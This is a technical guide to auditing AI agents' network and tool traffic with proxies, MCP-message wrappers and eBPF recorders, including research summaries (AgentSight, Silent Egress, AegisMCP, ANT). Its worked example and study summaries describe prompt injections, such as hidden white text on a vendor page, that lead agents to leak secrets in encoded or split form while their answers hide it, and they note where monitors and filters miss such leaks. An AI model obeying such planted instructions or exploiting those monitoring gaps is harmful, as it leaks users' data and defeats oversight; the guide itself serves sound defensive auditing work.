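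Some connections happen before the user asks for anything. The agent contacted McCanna's configured MCP server at startup. ironblue also saw version-check requests to a Google address and requests to GitHub, apparently for plugins. The recorder should therefore be running before the agent starts.

These hosts change between versions. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* lists a Google storage host only for versions before 2.1.116, so the version check ironblue saw may no longer go there. An older Anthropic page lists `statsig.anthropic.com` for usage data and `sentry.io` for error reports, but McCanna saw a Datadog host. Anthropic's current network page lists two optional Datadog hosts.

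Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` turns both off. Anthropic's *Environment variables* notes that any non-empty value counts, so even `0` turns the reports off. A new capture can confirm that they have stopped.

The current version still supports McCanna's three variables. It also trusts the operating system's certificate store by default, so a CA installed in the container's store should work without the third variable. It doesn't support SOCKS proxies. It reads variables from the shell only at startup, so changing them during a session has no effect.

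A settings file can override them too. If the company's file already sets an office proxy, that value replaces the one the auditor exported, and the traffic goes to the office proxy instead. The `/status` command shows the active proxy and the path of the extra CA file, but not whether the file loaded. To check that, the auditor has to start Claude Code with debug logging and read the log.

### When the capture breaks

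In addition to the planted request from the set-up checks, an auditor can open `http://mitm.it`, as mitmproxy's *Getting Started* suggests. That address shows mitmproxy's certificate page if the traffic is reaching the proxy.

The auditor should test encrypted requests with the agent as well as with `curl`. In *Fixing AI Coding CLIs Behind a Corporate Firewall*, Sean describes coding agents that stop with the error "unable to get local issuer certificate" while `curl` reaches the same server.

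According to C# Corner, Claude Code fails silently when it doesn't trust the proxy, and the only sign is an empty capture. Whether an error message appears may depend on the version or the network. mitmproxy's event log is more reliable than either symptom because it records `client connect` whenever a program reaches the proxy, even if no request follows.

| Failure | Symptom | What to do |
|---|---|---|
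| The program ignores the proxy setting | No `client connect`; a connection error in the closed environment, but a normal result on an open network | Use transparent mode, or local capture outside a container |
| `NO_PROXY`, a list of exceptions, includes the host | Other hosts appear in the capture and this one doesn't | Remove the host from the list |
| The program doesn't trust the CA | `client connect` but no request, often with a certificate error | Add the CA to the store this program reads |
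| The program accepts only one certificate | The same symptom, even though the CA is in the right store | Settle for metadata, or modify the program |
| The server requires a certificate from the client | The server refuses requests that work without the proxy | Give mitmproxy the test client's certificate |
| The proxy doesn't handle the protocol | Missing requests or unreadable data | Switch to a protocol it handles, or record elsewhere |
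| A child process lacks the settings | The parent's requests appear and the child's don't | Configure the child process itself |

A program that uses certificate pinning accepts only a certificate or key chosen in advance, so it rejects the proxy's certificate even if the auditor has installed the proxy's CA. mitmproxy's `ignore_hosts` option lets such connections through undecrypted, which is reasonable for a host that doesn't matter to the audit. Modifying the program can make the contents readable, but then the auditor is no longer testing the program that the company uses.

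A single certificate error is easy to overlook in an otherwise full capture. ironblue had one on a GitHub request and couldn't explain it. Perhaps a separate program with its own certificate settings, such as Git, made the request. Whatever the cause, the contents of that connection are missing from the record.

Protocol problems are harder to recognise. Mitmproxy's *Protocols* lists HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, as working in local capture and WireGuard modes, but doesn't list it for regular or transparent mode. In the closed container, a program that tries HTTP/3 should fall back to an older version or fail. Jain reports successful tests with Firefox and Chrome in *Mitmproxy 11*, but Chrome doesn't trust user-added certificate authorities for HTTP/3 connections. The documentation claims extensive testing only with curl, so an agent that controls a browser needs a separate test.

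If the company lets the assistant send e-mail as planned, the capture could have another gap. Mail programs often begin a connection in plain text and then switch to encryption with the STARTTLS command. mitmproxy doesn't detect the switch, so the capture could show the mail server's greeting followed by unreadable data. WebSocket traffic is readable, but mitmproxy records the contents of WebSocket "ping" messages only in its event log, so the auditor should save that log with the capture.

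### Child processes

A program normally passes its environment variables on to the programs it starts. A new program may not receive them all if a harness gives its tool servers a reduced set, or if the process that starts the program was already running when the variables were set.

Claude Code's background agents can lack the proxy variables even when launched from a terminal that has them. One supervisor process runs all the agents, and according to Anthropic, that process inherits the environment of whichever terminal started it first. If that terminal had no proxy variables, agents launched later won't have them either. Putting the variables in `~/.claude/settings.json` fixes this.

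Anthropic's *Network proxy* lists similar gaps in Claude Desktop when it uses models from a third-party provider. On Linux, commands in the sandboxed shell of Cowork, one of the app's working modes, receive no proxy settings and connect directly. Scripts that fetch credentials don't receive the settings either. If a session runs on another machine over SSH, a protocol for remote login, the agent uses that machine's network, so a recorder on the user's own computer can't see the agent's traffic.

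The model calls can help reveal these gaps. If a request to the model contains the text of Harrow Paper's web page but the capture has no fetch of that page, the fetch bypassed the proxy. A child process or a tool on the provider's own machines may have made it.

### Keeping the capture safe

A capture contains working keys, so the auditor should treat it like a list of passwords. McCanna's project keeps `mitm.txt` out of version control, and he tells readers to delete it when they finish. But an agent working in the same folder can still read a file that Git ignores, and might then send it to the model provider. The recorder should write to storage outside the agent's environment, in files that only the auditor's account can open.

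The same applies to the proxy's private key. An auditor who copies the whole `~/.mitmproxy` folder into the agent's container also copies the key.

Anyone else who needs the record should receive a redacted copy. Keys can appear in the `Authorization` and `X-Api-Key` headers, in cookies and page addresses, and in the text of requests and responses. Replacing each key with a fixed label, such as `ACCOUNTING-TEST-TOKEN`, is better than deleting it, because the label still shows which account the agent used and lets a reader compare the request with the expected-traffic list. The search for canary strings should come before redaction, which might remove them.

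The auditor issued the test keys, so they can easily check the redacted copy by searching it for each key, which should find nothing. The search should include encoded forms, since some login headers encode a name and password together.

The auditor should set a deletion date before the first run, perhaps 30 days after the findings are final. The auditor should also revoke the test keys as soon as testing ends, so that any forgotten copies are useless. The deletion must cover backups, the event log and the agent's own records. Claude Code, for example, keeps plain-text transcripts of its sessions under `~/.claude/projects/` for 30 days by default. Finally, the auditor removes the proxy's CA from every certificate store that trusts it and deletes the CA's private key.

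## Recording what the proxy cannot read

Tool messages and operating-system events cover most of what the proxy misses, such as calls to local tool servers and traffic from programs that reject the proxy's certificate. If an auditor can record neither, they have only metadata about encrypted traffic.

### Tool messages

The auditor puts a wrapper between the harness and the local accounting server to record what they exchange over standard input and output. The harness launches the wrapper, the wrapper launches the real server, and every message in either direction passes through the wrapper.

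This usually takes one change to the harness's configuration. If the entry for the accounting server runs `python3 accounting_server.py`, the auditor changes it as follows, with `mcp-recorder` standing for whichever wrapper they use:

```json
"accounting": {
  "command": "mcp-recorder",
  "args": ["--", "python3", "accounting_server.py"]
}
```

Wazuh's *MCP proxy* documents a wrapper that starts this way. The wrapper can also remove secrets from a call and block a reply that looks like prompt injection. Those features would change the behaviour under test, so the first runs should only log. CrowdStrike has a similar wrapper that uses the company's AIDR service to process tool descriptions, inputs and outputs. Because this wrapper makes its own connections, the expected-traffic list needs a row for them.

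A simple wrapper is also easy to write, because each message takes up one line. The wrapper passes every line on unchanged and stores a copy with the time and direction. It runs with the same rights as the harness, so an agent that can edit files could edit a log kept beside it. The wrapper should therefore send each copy out of the agent's environment immediately.

Suppose the company now wants to try the e-mail program, and the auditor switches on `send_email` for a test with a mailbox they own as the only recipient. The wrapper might log this call, shown here without the list of features the harness supports:

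```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 31, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "send_email",
   "arguments": {
     "to": "accounts@harrow-paper.example",
     "subject": "Invoice 4417",
     "body": "We paid invoice 4417 on 3 November."
   },
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "invoice-assistant", "version": "1.4"}
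   }
 }}
```

The main part of the reply could look like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 31,
 "result": {
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Message sent."}],
   "isError": false
 }}
```

The auditor should keep these fields:

| Field | Added by | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time and direction | Wrapper | Places the message beside the network record |
| Run label, server name and process number | Wrapper | Tells apart servers and runs that reuse message numbers |
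| `id` | Harness | Pairs a call with its reply |
| `method`, tool name and full `arguments` | Harness | Shows what the model asked the tool to do |
| Full `content`, and `isError` | Tool server | Shows what the model read next, including any injected text |
| Protocol version and client details in `_meta` | Harness | Shows whether an update came between two runs |

The replies to `tools/list` are worth keeping in full as well, since a changed tool description can change the agent's behaviour.

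Older web-based tool servers, which follow the November 2025 revision, label each session with a number that every later request must include (Model Context Protocol, 2026, before-and-after example). The current revision removes that number (Model Context Protocol, 2026, changelog), so the auditor has to supply the run label. A server that keeps state between calls now gives the model a handle to pass back as an ordinary argument. If `send_email` needed a handle from an earlier `draft_email` call, the auditor could use it to link the two calls.

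Model Context Protocol (2026), in its current rules for standard input and output, also forbids a server from writing its own requests to the harness. The server must put any question for the user in a reply. If the log shows a request from the server, the server either follows an older revision or breaks the rule.

The wrapper records only servers that start through it. Some harnesses also read a project's configuration file, such as `.mcp.json`, which might start another copy of the server without the wrapper. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that its detector missed servers declared in project files because it read only the configuration in the user's profile. The auditor can check that every tool server in the list of running processes has the wrapper as its parent.

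Tools built into the harness don't use MCP. Wazuh uses a separate collector to record Claude Code's local shell commands and file writes, which it notes an MCP proxy can't observe. According to Elastic's *Claude Code*, the harness can also export its own records of shell commands, file operations, MCP calls, model requests and permission decisions. In Claude Code versions before 2.1.101, the more detailed traces may include prompts and tool content even when the privacy settings exclude them. The exported records don't rely on the model's account of events, but the harness must log events accurately.

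### Operating-system events

On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel and have them run whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a new connection or an opened file. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and won't corrupt memory.

When the e-mail tool server connects to a mail service, it makes a `connect` system call. An eBPF program attached to that call can record the time, process ID and destination address. Other eBPF programs record each new process and its parent, so the auditor can trace the connection back through the tool server to the harness.

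In the Docker arrangement from earlier, the address in these records is usually the proxy's, because programs connect to the proxy first. The proxy's log has the real destination. To match the records to the log, the auditor also records the local port number of each connection. If process 5120 connected from port 41822 and the proxy received a request for `mail.example` from port 41822, that process made the request.

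eBPF can also read data before encryption. Many programs pass plain text to a function called `SSL_write`, which encrypts it, and receive decrypted replies from `SSL_read`. An eBPF program attached to these functions copies the text on its way in or out. It presents no certificate of its own, so it can work even with a program that uses certificate pinning.

The auditor has to attach the eBPF program to the copy of the function that each program uses. Claude Code and Node.js have the encryption library built into their own executables, so a hook on the system's copy captures nothing from them. A tool server written in Python may use the system's copy. The auditor should send a planted request from each program and confirm that its text appears in the capture.

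A container shares the host's kernel, so the recorder can run on the host, outside the agent's reach. With a virtual machine, the recorder has to run inside the guest system, where an agent with administrator rights could stop it.

### AgentSight

The monitoring tool in *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), introduced earlier, combines both kinds of eBPF recording. To limit clutter, it keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

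It then links each response from the model to later events by checking whether a process descends from the agent, whether an event falls within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in a system call. A second language model reads the linked record and writes an explanation with a confidence score.

The paper says these signals can "definitively establish" what caused what, which seems too strong. Two events can happen close together in time by chance. The time window would also miss a connection if a tool server held data for a minute before sending it. The process tree would still catch that connection if the server made it itself, but not if the server had handed the job to a scheduler that was already running.

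In the main test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to read `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, and send it to a collection server. The agent followed the instruction. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the page fetch to the transfer, and merged them into 37. The second model rated an attack as highly likely because the actions didn't fit the task.

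In two other tests, the tool showed an agent repeating the same failed web search and a team of six agents delaying one another with locked files. The tool's developers chose all three demonstrations, and the paper gives no rate of false alarms on ordinary work. The demonstrations show that the record can contain a whole attack, but not how often the second model would notice one. That model also reads the attacker's text and might follow instructions in it, so its verdict is a reason to examine the recorded events, which are the evidence.

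The cost in speed appears small:

| Task for Claude Code | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9%, from three runs of each task with the tool and three without. Response times from a hosted model vary, so a difference of about one second in the code-writing task could be due to chance. Either way, the overhead is too low to be a reason not to use the tool in an audit.

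The current documentation, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, gives this command for recording Claude Code on Linux:

```bash
sudo agentsight record -- claude
```

Only the probes get administrator rights, and the agent runs as the ordinary user. The `record` command finds Claude Code's built-in encryption library automatically, but the auditor has to supply the program's path to attach to a copy of Claude Code that is already running. The eBPF recorder cannot record the desktop coding agent Cursor, partly because Cursor usually runs on Windows or macOS.

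Two of AgentSight's defaults could mislead an auditor. Its live view, `top`, falls back to process snapshots and the agent's own session files if it lacks the permissions to use eBPF, so the auditor might mistake the agent's log for an independent record. `record` saves its database in the current folder, which is often where the agent is working, so the auditor should save it elsewhere, as with the proxy's capture.

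### How many actions the controls check

The guardscope tests described earlier covered several more arrangements of controls. Toyoda and colleagues ran the same 15 actions under each one, seven of them tool calls and the rest direct actions such as file writes and new connections:

| Control | Tool calls checked (of 7) | Other actions checked (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for web-based tool servers | Only those sent over HTTP | 0 |
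| The same gateway, with all other network exits closed | Only those sent over HTTP | 0, but the closed exits blocked 2 |
| Gateway for web-based and local tool servers, exits closed | 7 | 0, but the closed exits blocked 2 |
| Harness permissions, with or without a gateway | 7 | 0 |
| ActPlane, in the kernel | 0 | 7 |

ActPlane allowed six of the actions it checked and stopped one, a new process. Outside the tool calls, it missed one action, a message sent over UDP, which also carries name lookups. Its documentation mentions this gap. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions named in the paper. An update to the host machine could therefore disable a working recorder, which is another reason to plant a test event before every run.

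By these counts, harness permissions and ActPlane together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't test that combination. A second gateway would still have checked only tool calls. Gateways are the largest group in their survey of existing products, and ActPlane is the only control they classify as running in the kernel. A company that buys two or three gateways may well have several records of the same tool calls but no record of a script that connects to the network by itself.

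"Checked" means only that the control made a decision about the action. It might have made the wrong one.

Kernel events don't name the tool call behind them, so the researchers gave each test action its own target. An auditor can do the same by using a different vendor's site for every test of `fetch_page`, so that the destination identifies the call. The researchers also put an identifier in the `_meta` part of tool calls and expected each control to repeat it in its log, so that an invented identifier would stand out. An auditor with several recorders could copy this, but the tool server would also receive the identifier. With a single wrapper, it is better to keep the identifier only in the log.

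### Joining a call to its connections

Suppose that in the e-mail test the tool server rejects the proxy's certificate, and the auditor has set the proxy to pass its connections through undecrypted. The destination rules are still only logging. The combined record of call 31 might look like this:

| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02.118 | Wrapper | Call 31: `send_email`, one recipient, one line of text |
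| 10:14:02.140 | Kernel events and network metadata | Process 5120, the e-mail tool server, connects to `mail.example` and sends 3 KB |
| 10:14:02.395 | Kernel events and network metadata | Process 5120 connects to `archive.example` and sends 61 KB |
| 10:14:02.910 | Wrapper | Reply 31: "Message sent." |

The first connection fits the call, since a one-line message, its headers and the start of an encrypted connection could easily take 3 KB. Nothing in the call accounts for the second connection, and the reply doesn't mention it. The tool messages alone would show a normal e-mail, and the network metadata alone would show two transfers without identifying which tool made them.

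The auditor still doesn't know what the 61 KB contained. It could be a copy of the message with other data attached, or a crash report left over from an earlier run. A few more tests can narrow this down:

1. Leave the tool server running for ten minutes without a call. If it contacts `archive.example` anyway, the e-mail may not be the cause.
2. Repeat the call several times, with pauses, and see whether the second connection follows each time.
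3. Add 20 KB of random letters to the message. If the second transfer grows by about as much as the first, it probably includes the message.
4. Look at the files that process 5120 opened just before it connected. An export of the ledger among them would be a strong lead.
5. Attach an eBPF program to the tool server's encryption function and read the data directly.

The third test needs random letters because a program may compress ordinary text. The tests should run one call at a time, since simultaneous calls to the same server would have overlapping connections. Recording should continue for a while after the last call, in case the server delays a transfer.

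This kind of join fails if the server requests the unwanted copy over the expected connection, for example by adding a hidden recipient to the request it sends to `mail.example`. The record would then show one call and one connection of about the right size, and only the decrypted request would reveal the recipient.

*AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a collector that automatically matches MCP calls to network connections in smart homes, where an agent might control locks and cameras. A proxy logs each call's time, session, tool, server, status and result length, but by default not the contents. A separate monitor logs the destination, port and size of each outgoing connection. The collector matches the two logs by time and session, in ten-second windows.

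For a tool whose declared job is to send data, such as `http_post`, AegisMCP's proxy generates the connection record from the call instead of waiting for the monitor. An auditor shouldn't copy this, because a record made from the call will always match the call, even if the tool connected somewhere else.

The researchers tested a detector on one to two days of simulated household activity, with attacks in about a tenth of the sessions. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, the detector found 55.7% of the attacks from the joined record. A detector that used only traffic found 12.7%, and one that used mainly the order of the tool calls found 22.8%. Some of the difference may arise because the detectors use different kinds of model. The labels also came from simple rules, some of which resemble the patterns that AegisMCP looks for. The results still suggest that the joined record is more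 informative than either half, and that an automatic detector would miss many attacks.

AegisMCP treats actions that bypass MCP as outside its scope, but an auditor shouldn't.

### Metadata alone

Sometimes the auditor can see only encrypted traffic, for example because the agent runs on a machine they can't change. They can still compare its destinations and sizes with the expected-traffic list. A 61 KB transfer to an unlisted host is suspicious even if the auditor can't read it.

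Even the destination may be uncertain, because many services share the addresses of large content-delivery networks. Canale and Soulis tested a detector that identified such services from a Windows computer's temporary store of recent name lookups. The store kept the name for only one to five minutes, after which a scan could no longer attribute the connection. An agent that worked on and off showed up in about one scan in three. An auditor should therefore record name lookups and connections continuously rather than take occasional snapshots.

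They also compared agents with "behavioural twins", the same programs talking to a service unrelated to AI. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent, while the detector that also considered the remote service's identity flagged none. The test had only 12 artificial agents on one computer, but the argument holds more widely. A script that runs commands and keeps a connection open looks much the same whichever service it contacts.

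The best evidence on how much metadata shows about an agent's work comes from a dataset published in October 2026. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,114 agent runs on 20 kinds of task, covering programming, general questions, scientific evidence, operating applications and cybersecurity misuse. Each run had its own network namespace. The researchers captured every packet, logged the agent's model and tool calls, and used the shared clock to match traffic with steps. A language model labelled the 40,049 steps, and the researchers sorted the labels into 47 groups with AI assistance. A spot check of 2,000 samples found no substantial errors.

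McCanna's test of Claude Code left open where traffic goes during a web search. In one example from the dataset, most of it went to the model service, because Claude Code passes the search on to that service. A page fetch went directly to the site, as in McCanna's test. The example used Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, so an auditor with another set-up should still check.

Li and colleagues then tested existing traffic classifiers on packet sizes, timing and direction, with network addresses hidden:

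| Question | Methods tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Was the run malicious? | 13 | 0.904 to 0.981 |
| Which of the five kinds of work was it? | 13 | 0.431 to 0.727 |
| Which of the 47 groups does this step belong to? | 8 | 0.355 to 0.462 |

The first row makes detection look better than it is. The test set had 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a program that always answered "harmless" would score 0.904. A method called AWF got the same score and found three of the 20 malicious runs, so it must also have raised three false alarms. Seven of the 13 methods found fewer than half of the malicious runs.

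Deep Fingerprinting did much better, catching 17 of the 20 malicious runs and raising false alarms on about 1% of harmless ones. Its alarms would be less useful where misuse is rare. If one run in 1,000 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 13 would be genuine.

Detection also depended on the type of misuse. Four methods found nearly all the attacks on websites, which involve scanning and other distinctive traffic, but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Those runs looked like ordinary programming. The dataset's misuse tasks don't include leaks through a permitted tool, such as an agent putting payment data in the address of a page it requests. Such a leak would probably be at least as hard to spot, because the request can be almost the same size as a legitimate one.

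The step classifiers sometimes confused even basic actions. In one result, 37 of 204 page-fetching steps were classified as searches. An auditor therefore shouldn't present tool calls reconstructed from packet timing as a record of what the agent did. But an auditor normally knows the destination addresses, which the researchers hid, so these figures understate how accurately an auditor could check traffic against an allowlist.

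*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of which agent somebody is using. Its system, AgentPrint, learns the traffic patterns of 50 known agents in order to recognise them, and it reached an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect. For five broad types of behaviour, such as web search or image generation, the score was 0.924.

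Both figures come from traffic between users and agents hosted online. They don't cover the connections between an agent and its tools, so they can't show whether the invoice assistant's e-mail server made an undeclared transfer. The 0.866 applies to traffic from the 50 agents that AgentPrint has learned. When unfamiliar agents were included, the typical score was lower but still above 0.80. A match could support a claim that staff are using a particular agent, but not a claim about what data the agent sent.

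The study also shows that metadata itself is sensitive. Zhang and colleagues used metadata from 49 real participants' agents to guess each person's occupation from 12 categories. The correct category was among their top three guesses 69.1% of the time. A metadata log from real staff therefore needs the same protection as a decrypted capture, even though it contains no readable messages.

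## Reading the capture and finding data that should not have left

A capture from an afternoon of test runs can contain thousands of requests, nearly all routine. The auditor compares them with the expected-traffic list in a fixed order, starting with host names, which are quick to check, and ending with a search for data that a program may have encoded.

### The reading order

1. Unknown destinations. The auditor lists each host in the capture once, with its number of requests, and crosses off the hosts on the expected-traffic list.
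2. Unexpected methods. A POST to a host that should receive only GETs can carry a whole document in its body, and it may change something at the other end.
3. Fields that aren't on the list. These can be in the address, the headers, the cookies or the body. The auditor groups requests that share a host, a method and a set of field names, then reads at least one from each group in full.
4. Sizes and frequencies. A request may be larger than the list allows, or a tool may send five requests where one would do.
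5. Canary strings, in plain or encoded form.

With mitmproxy, the host check and a plain canary search take one line each:

```bash
# Requests to hosts that are not on the list
mitmdump -nr run12.flow '! ~d "^(model|directory|accounting|harrow-paper)[.]example$"'

# Requests with a canary string in the address, headers or body
mitmdump -nr run12.flow '~u HP7Q4M2XK9 | ~hq HP7Q4M2XK9 | ~bq HP7Q4M2XK9'
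```

The canary search takes seconds, but it finds only the records that the auditor marked, so the destination check is still needed when the search finds nothing. For example, if a tool server sends the clerk's name to an analytics firm, the request will contain no canary string, but the destination check will catch it.

The plain search also misses encoded copies. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes a search routine that an auditor can reproduce. The routine decompresses the data, decodes base64 and URL encoding, and then searches for each value in several forms, including upper and lower case, hexadecimal, base32, base64 and common hashes.

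Decoding first matters because the same string can look different in base64 depending on its position in a record. Base64 rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols, three bytes at a time. On its own, `HP7Q4M2XK9` becomes `SFA3UTRNMlhLOQ==`, but in a longer record the groups of three may begin elsewhere, so a search for that exact form can fail. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that can't simply be decoded, so the auditor can only hash the canary string and look for a match, which works if the program hashed that string alone.

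### Ten requests from one question

Suppose the clerk asks, "Have we paid Harrow Paper for invoice 4417, and what is their accounts address?" The destination rules are still only logging. The capture has ten requests, and the auditor has used the kernel events to add the sender:

| No. | Sender | Request | Sent | Received | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness | POST `model.example/v1/messages` | 82 KB | 1 KB | Expected |
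| 2 | Harness | POST `directory.example/search` | 1 KB | 3 KB | Expected, after a check |
| 3 | Harness | POST `model.example/v1/messages` | 85 KB | 1 KB | Expected |
| 4 | Accounting tool server | GET `accounting.example/payments?vendor=Harrow+Paper&invoice=4417&expand=vendors` | 1 KB | 62 KB | Excessive |
| 5 | Accounting tool server | POST `metrics.example/v2/batch` | 2 KB | 0 KB | Unexplained |
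| 6 | Harness | POST `model.example/v1/messages` | 147 KB | 1 KB | Excessive |
| 7 | Harness | GET `harrow-paper.example/contact` | 1 KB | 4 KB | Expected |
| 8 | Harness | POST `model.example/v1/messages` | 151 KB | 1 KB | Excessive, same data as 6 |
| 9 | Harness | GET `harrow-paper.example/status?ref=SFA3UTRNMlhLOQ==` | 1 KB | 1 KB | Leak |
| 10 | Harness | POST `model.example/v1/messages` | 152 KB | 1 KB | Excessive, same data as 6 |

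An expected request matches the list. An excessive request goes to a permitted destination but sends or fetches more than the job needs. A leak puts data somewhere that isn't allowed to receive it. The auditor marks a request as unexplained if they can't yet tell what it contained or why a program sent it.

The destination check finds a request to `metrics.example`. The request body is in a binary format with no readable text, and the tool server's documentation doesn't mention the host. The auditor can investigate with the same repeat tests used for the unexplained 61 KB transfer in the e-mail example. The host stays off the allowlist until the tests explain the request.

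The method check flags the directory search because it was sent as a POST but is listed as a GET. According to the directory's documentation, searches now use POST, and the request body contains only the vendor's name. The auditor corrects the row and records the reason and date.

Two fields aren't on the list. One is `expand=vendors` in the request to the accounting service. In the log of tool messages, the model supplied only a vendor and an invoice number, so the tool server must have added this field. The other is `ref` in the second request to Harrow Paper's site. It could be an ordinary tracking code from a link on the page, so the auditor notes it and moves on.

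The sizes are all within their limits, including the 1 MB limit on requests to the model. But those requests jump from 85 KB to 147 KB right after a 62 KB reply from the accounting service, so the harness evidently passed the whole reply to the model.

The frequency check finds two fetches from Harrow Paper's site for a question that needed one page. A second fetch isn't suspicious in itself. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) recorded one to four requests per prompt, depending on the tool, when coding agents and assistants read a documentation site. Each tool's count stayed the same over three trials, so comparing a tool with its own baseline is more informative than comparing it with another tool.

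Finally, the auditor searches for the canary strings. `HP7Q4M2XK9`, from the note on invoice 4417, appears in the later requests to the model, as it should. `LW3T8R6BN5` appears there too, although it belongs to a vendor nobody asked about. It appears in three requests because the harness resends the conversation each time, but the auditor should report one finding, with `expand=vendors` as its cause. Excess data like this is easy to overlook because the agent still gives the right answer. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) recommends evaluating capability and safety separately for this reason.

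The decoded `ref` value is `HP7Q4M2XK9`. Harrow Paper's site may receive page addresses but not the contents of the company's records, so this request is a leak. The request was 1 KB and used a permitted method to reach a permitted host.

### Reading the replies

To find out why the agent made that request, the auditor searches the earlier replies for `status?ref=`. The string appears in the reply to request 7, in white text at the foot of the contact page. The text is an instruction for assistants to confirm each invoice by adding its reference, in base64, to that address. The auditor puts this reply beside the request in the report because it shows that the page, not the accounting tool, caused the leak.

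The auditor should read replies even when every request looks normal, because a model that ignores an injected instruction in one run may follow it in the next. Such instructions can be in parts of a page that a person never sees, such as HTML comments or the description written for search engines. A reply can also redirect the harness to a different host, so the auditor should follow each redirect to the final host and check that host against the list.

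The clerk wouldn't have noticed anything, because the agent's answer gave the right payment date and the right address and didn't mention the status page.

### Silent Egress

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack and showed that the final answer often hides it. They built an agent that automatically previews web pages, placed secret data in its context and gave it pages with hidden instructions. They judged each run by what arrived at the attacker's server. An agent can write a good summary while sending a secret elsewhere, so a check of the summary would count that run as safe.

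The user's message was always "summarize this page". The page contained an instruction, presented as a connectivity check, to make a web request with the user's access key in the address. The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the key in one request or in four pieces. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

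In 423 runs (88.1%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. In 95% of those successful attacks, the agent's answer gave no sign of it. However, the 88.1% counts requests, whether or not they contained the secret. The rates for the 16 combinations give these counts:

| Instruction | Runs | Any request reached the attacker | First request contained secret data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the secret in one request | 240 | 238 | 232 |
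| Send it in four pieces | 240 | 185 | 63 |

Secret data was therefore in the first request in about 61% of all runs. The figures for split secrets need some caution because the paper reports a rate of 26.3% for the first request alone but only 15.8% for the first three. By the paper's own definition, the first three requests include the first, so their rate cannot be lower.

Searching a capture for the whole canary string won't find a key that was split into pieces, and a four-character piece looks like an ordinary reference. The auditor can join all the values sent to one host, in the order they were sent, and search the result. Numbered fields such as `shard=0&total=4`, which the attack used, make the pieces easier to spot.

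Lan and colleagues also ran 120 tests with harmless pages, and none produced a request to the attacker's server. They call this a false-positive rate of zero. This result shows that the injected text caused the requests in the other tests, but it doesn't show that an auditor would have no false alarms. The harmless pages gave the agent no reason to contact that server, and a real auditor doesn't know the attacker's address beforehand.

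In a smaller test, they compared defences on direct visits with the instruction in the page body, 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Agent tried to send | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
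| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is easy to explain because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list. The allowlist would not have stopped the leak to Harrow Paper's site, which is on the list.

The last two rows are odd because a filter that checks outgoing requests acts after the model has written them, so it shouldn't reduce the number of attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when the filter is on, but they don't describe anything that would tell the model the filter is on. The test may have counted attempts differently for these filters.

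The filter for random-looking values also misses short ones. It measures entropy, which is higher when a string's characters are more varied, and blocks values above 4 bits per character. A string of 16 characters or fewer can't exceed that threshold, however random it is. The leaked `SFA3UTRNMlhLOQ==` has about 3.9 bits per character and would pass. Invoice numbers, amounts and many account numbers are also short enough to pass.

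The leak rates probably don't carry over to a commercial agent, because the test used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, with the secret in plain view and a minimal system prompt. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because the attacks were simple, but they also say the set-up favoured the attacker. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they didn't test any. The finding that an agent's answers can differ from its traffic is more useful to an auditor, and it doesn't depend on the exact leak rate.

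### Published audits of AI assistants

Researchers have used similar methods on commercial products. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) used mitmproxy to study browser extensions that summarise pages and answer questions about them. Two audits of chatbot websites followed in 2026, one by Jazlan and colleagues in April and a larger one, *Penny for Your Prompts*, by Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues.

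| Audit | Products | Method | Main counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vekaria and colleagues | 10 browser assistants | 20 websites with each assistant, 200 tests in all; half the sites were private, such as a health portal | 9 of 10 generated answers through their makers' servers; 1 sent form entries; 1 sent users' questions to Google Analytics |
| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 chatbots | One sensitive prompt, "pregnancy test near me", with all traffic recorded | 17 shared data with a third party; 15 shared the conversation's address or identifier; 3 shared readable conversation text with Microsoft Clarity |
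| Bekos and colleagues | 42 chatbots | Several prompts and actions per session, then a modified browser that logs what each script reads | 21 sent conversation titles to trackers; 9 sent users' exact prompts |

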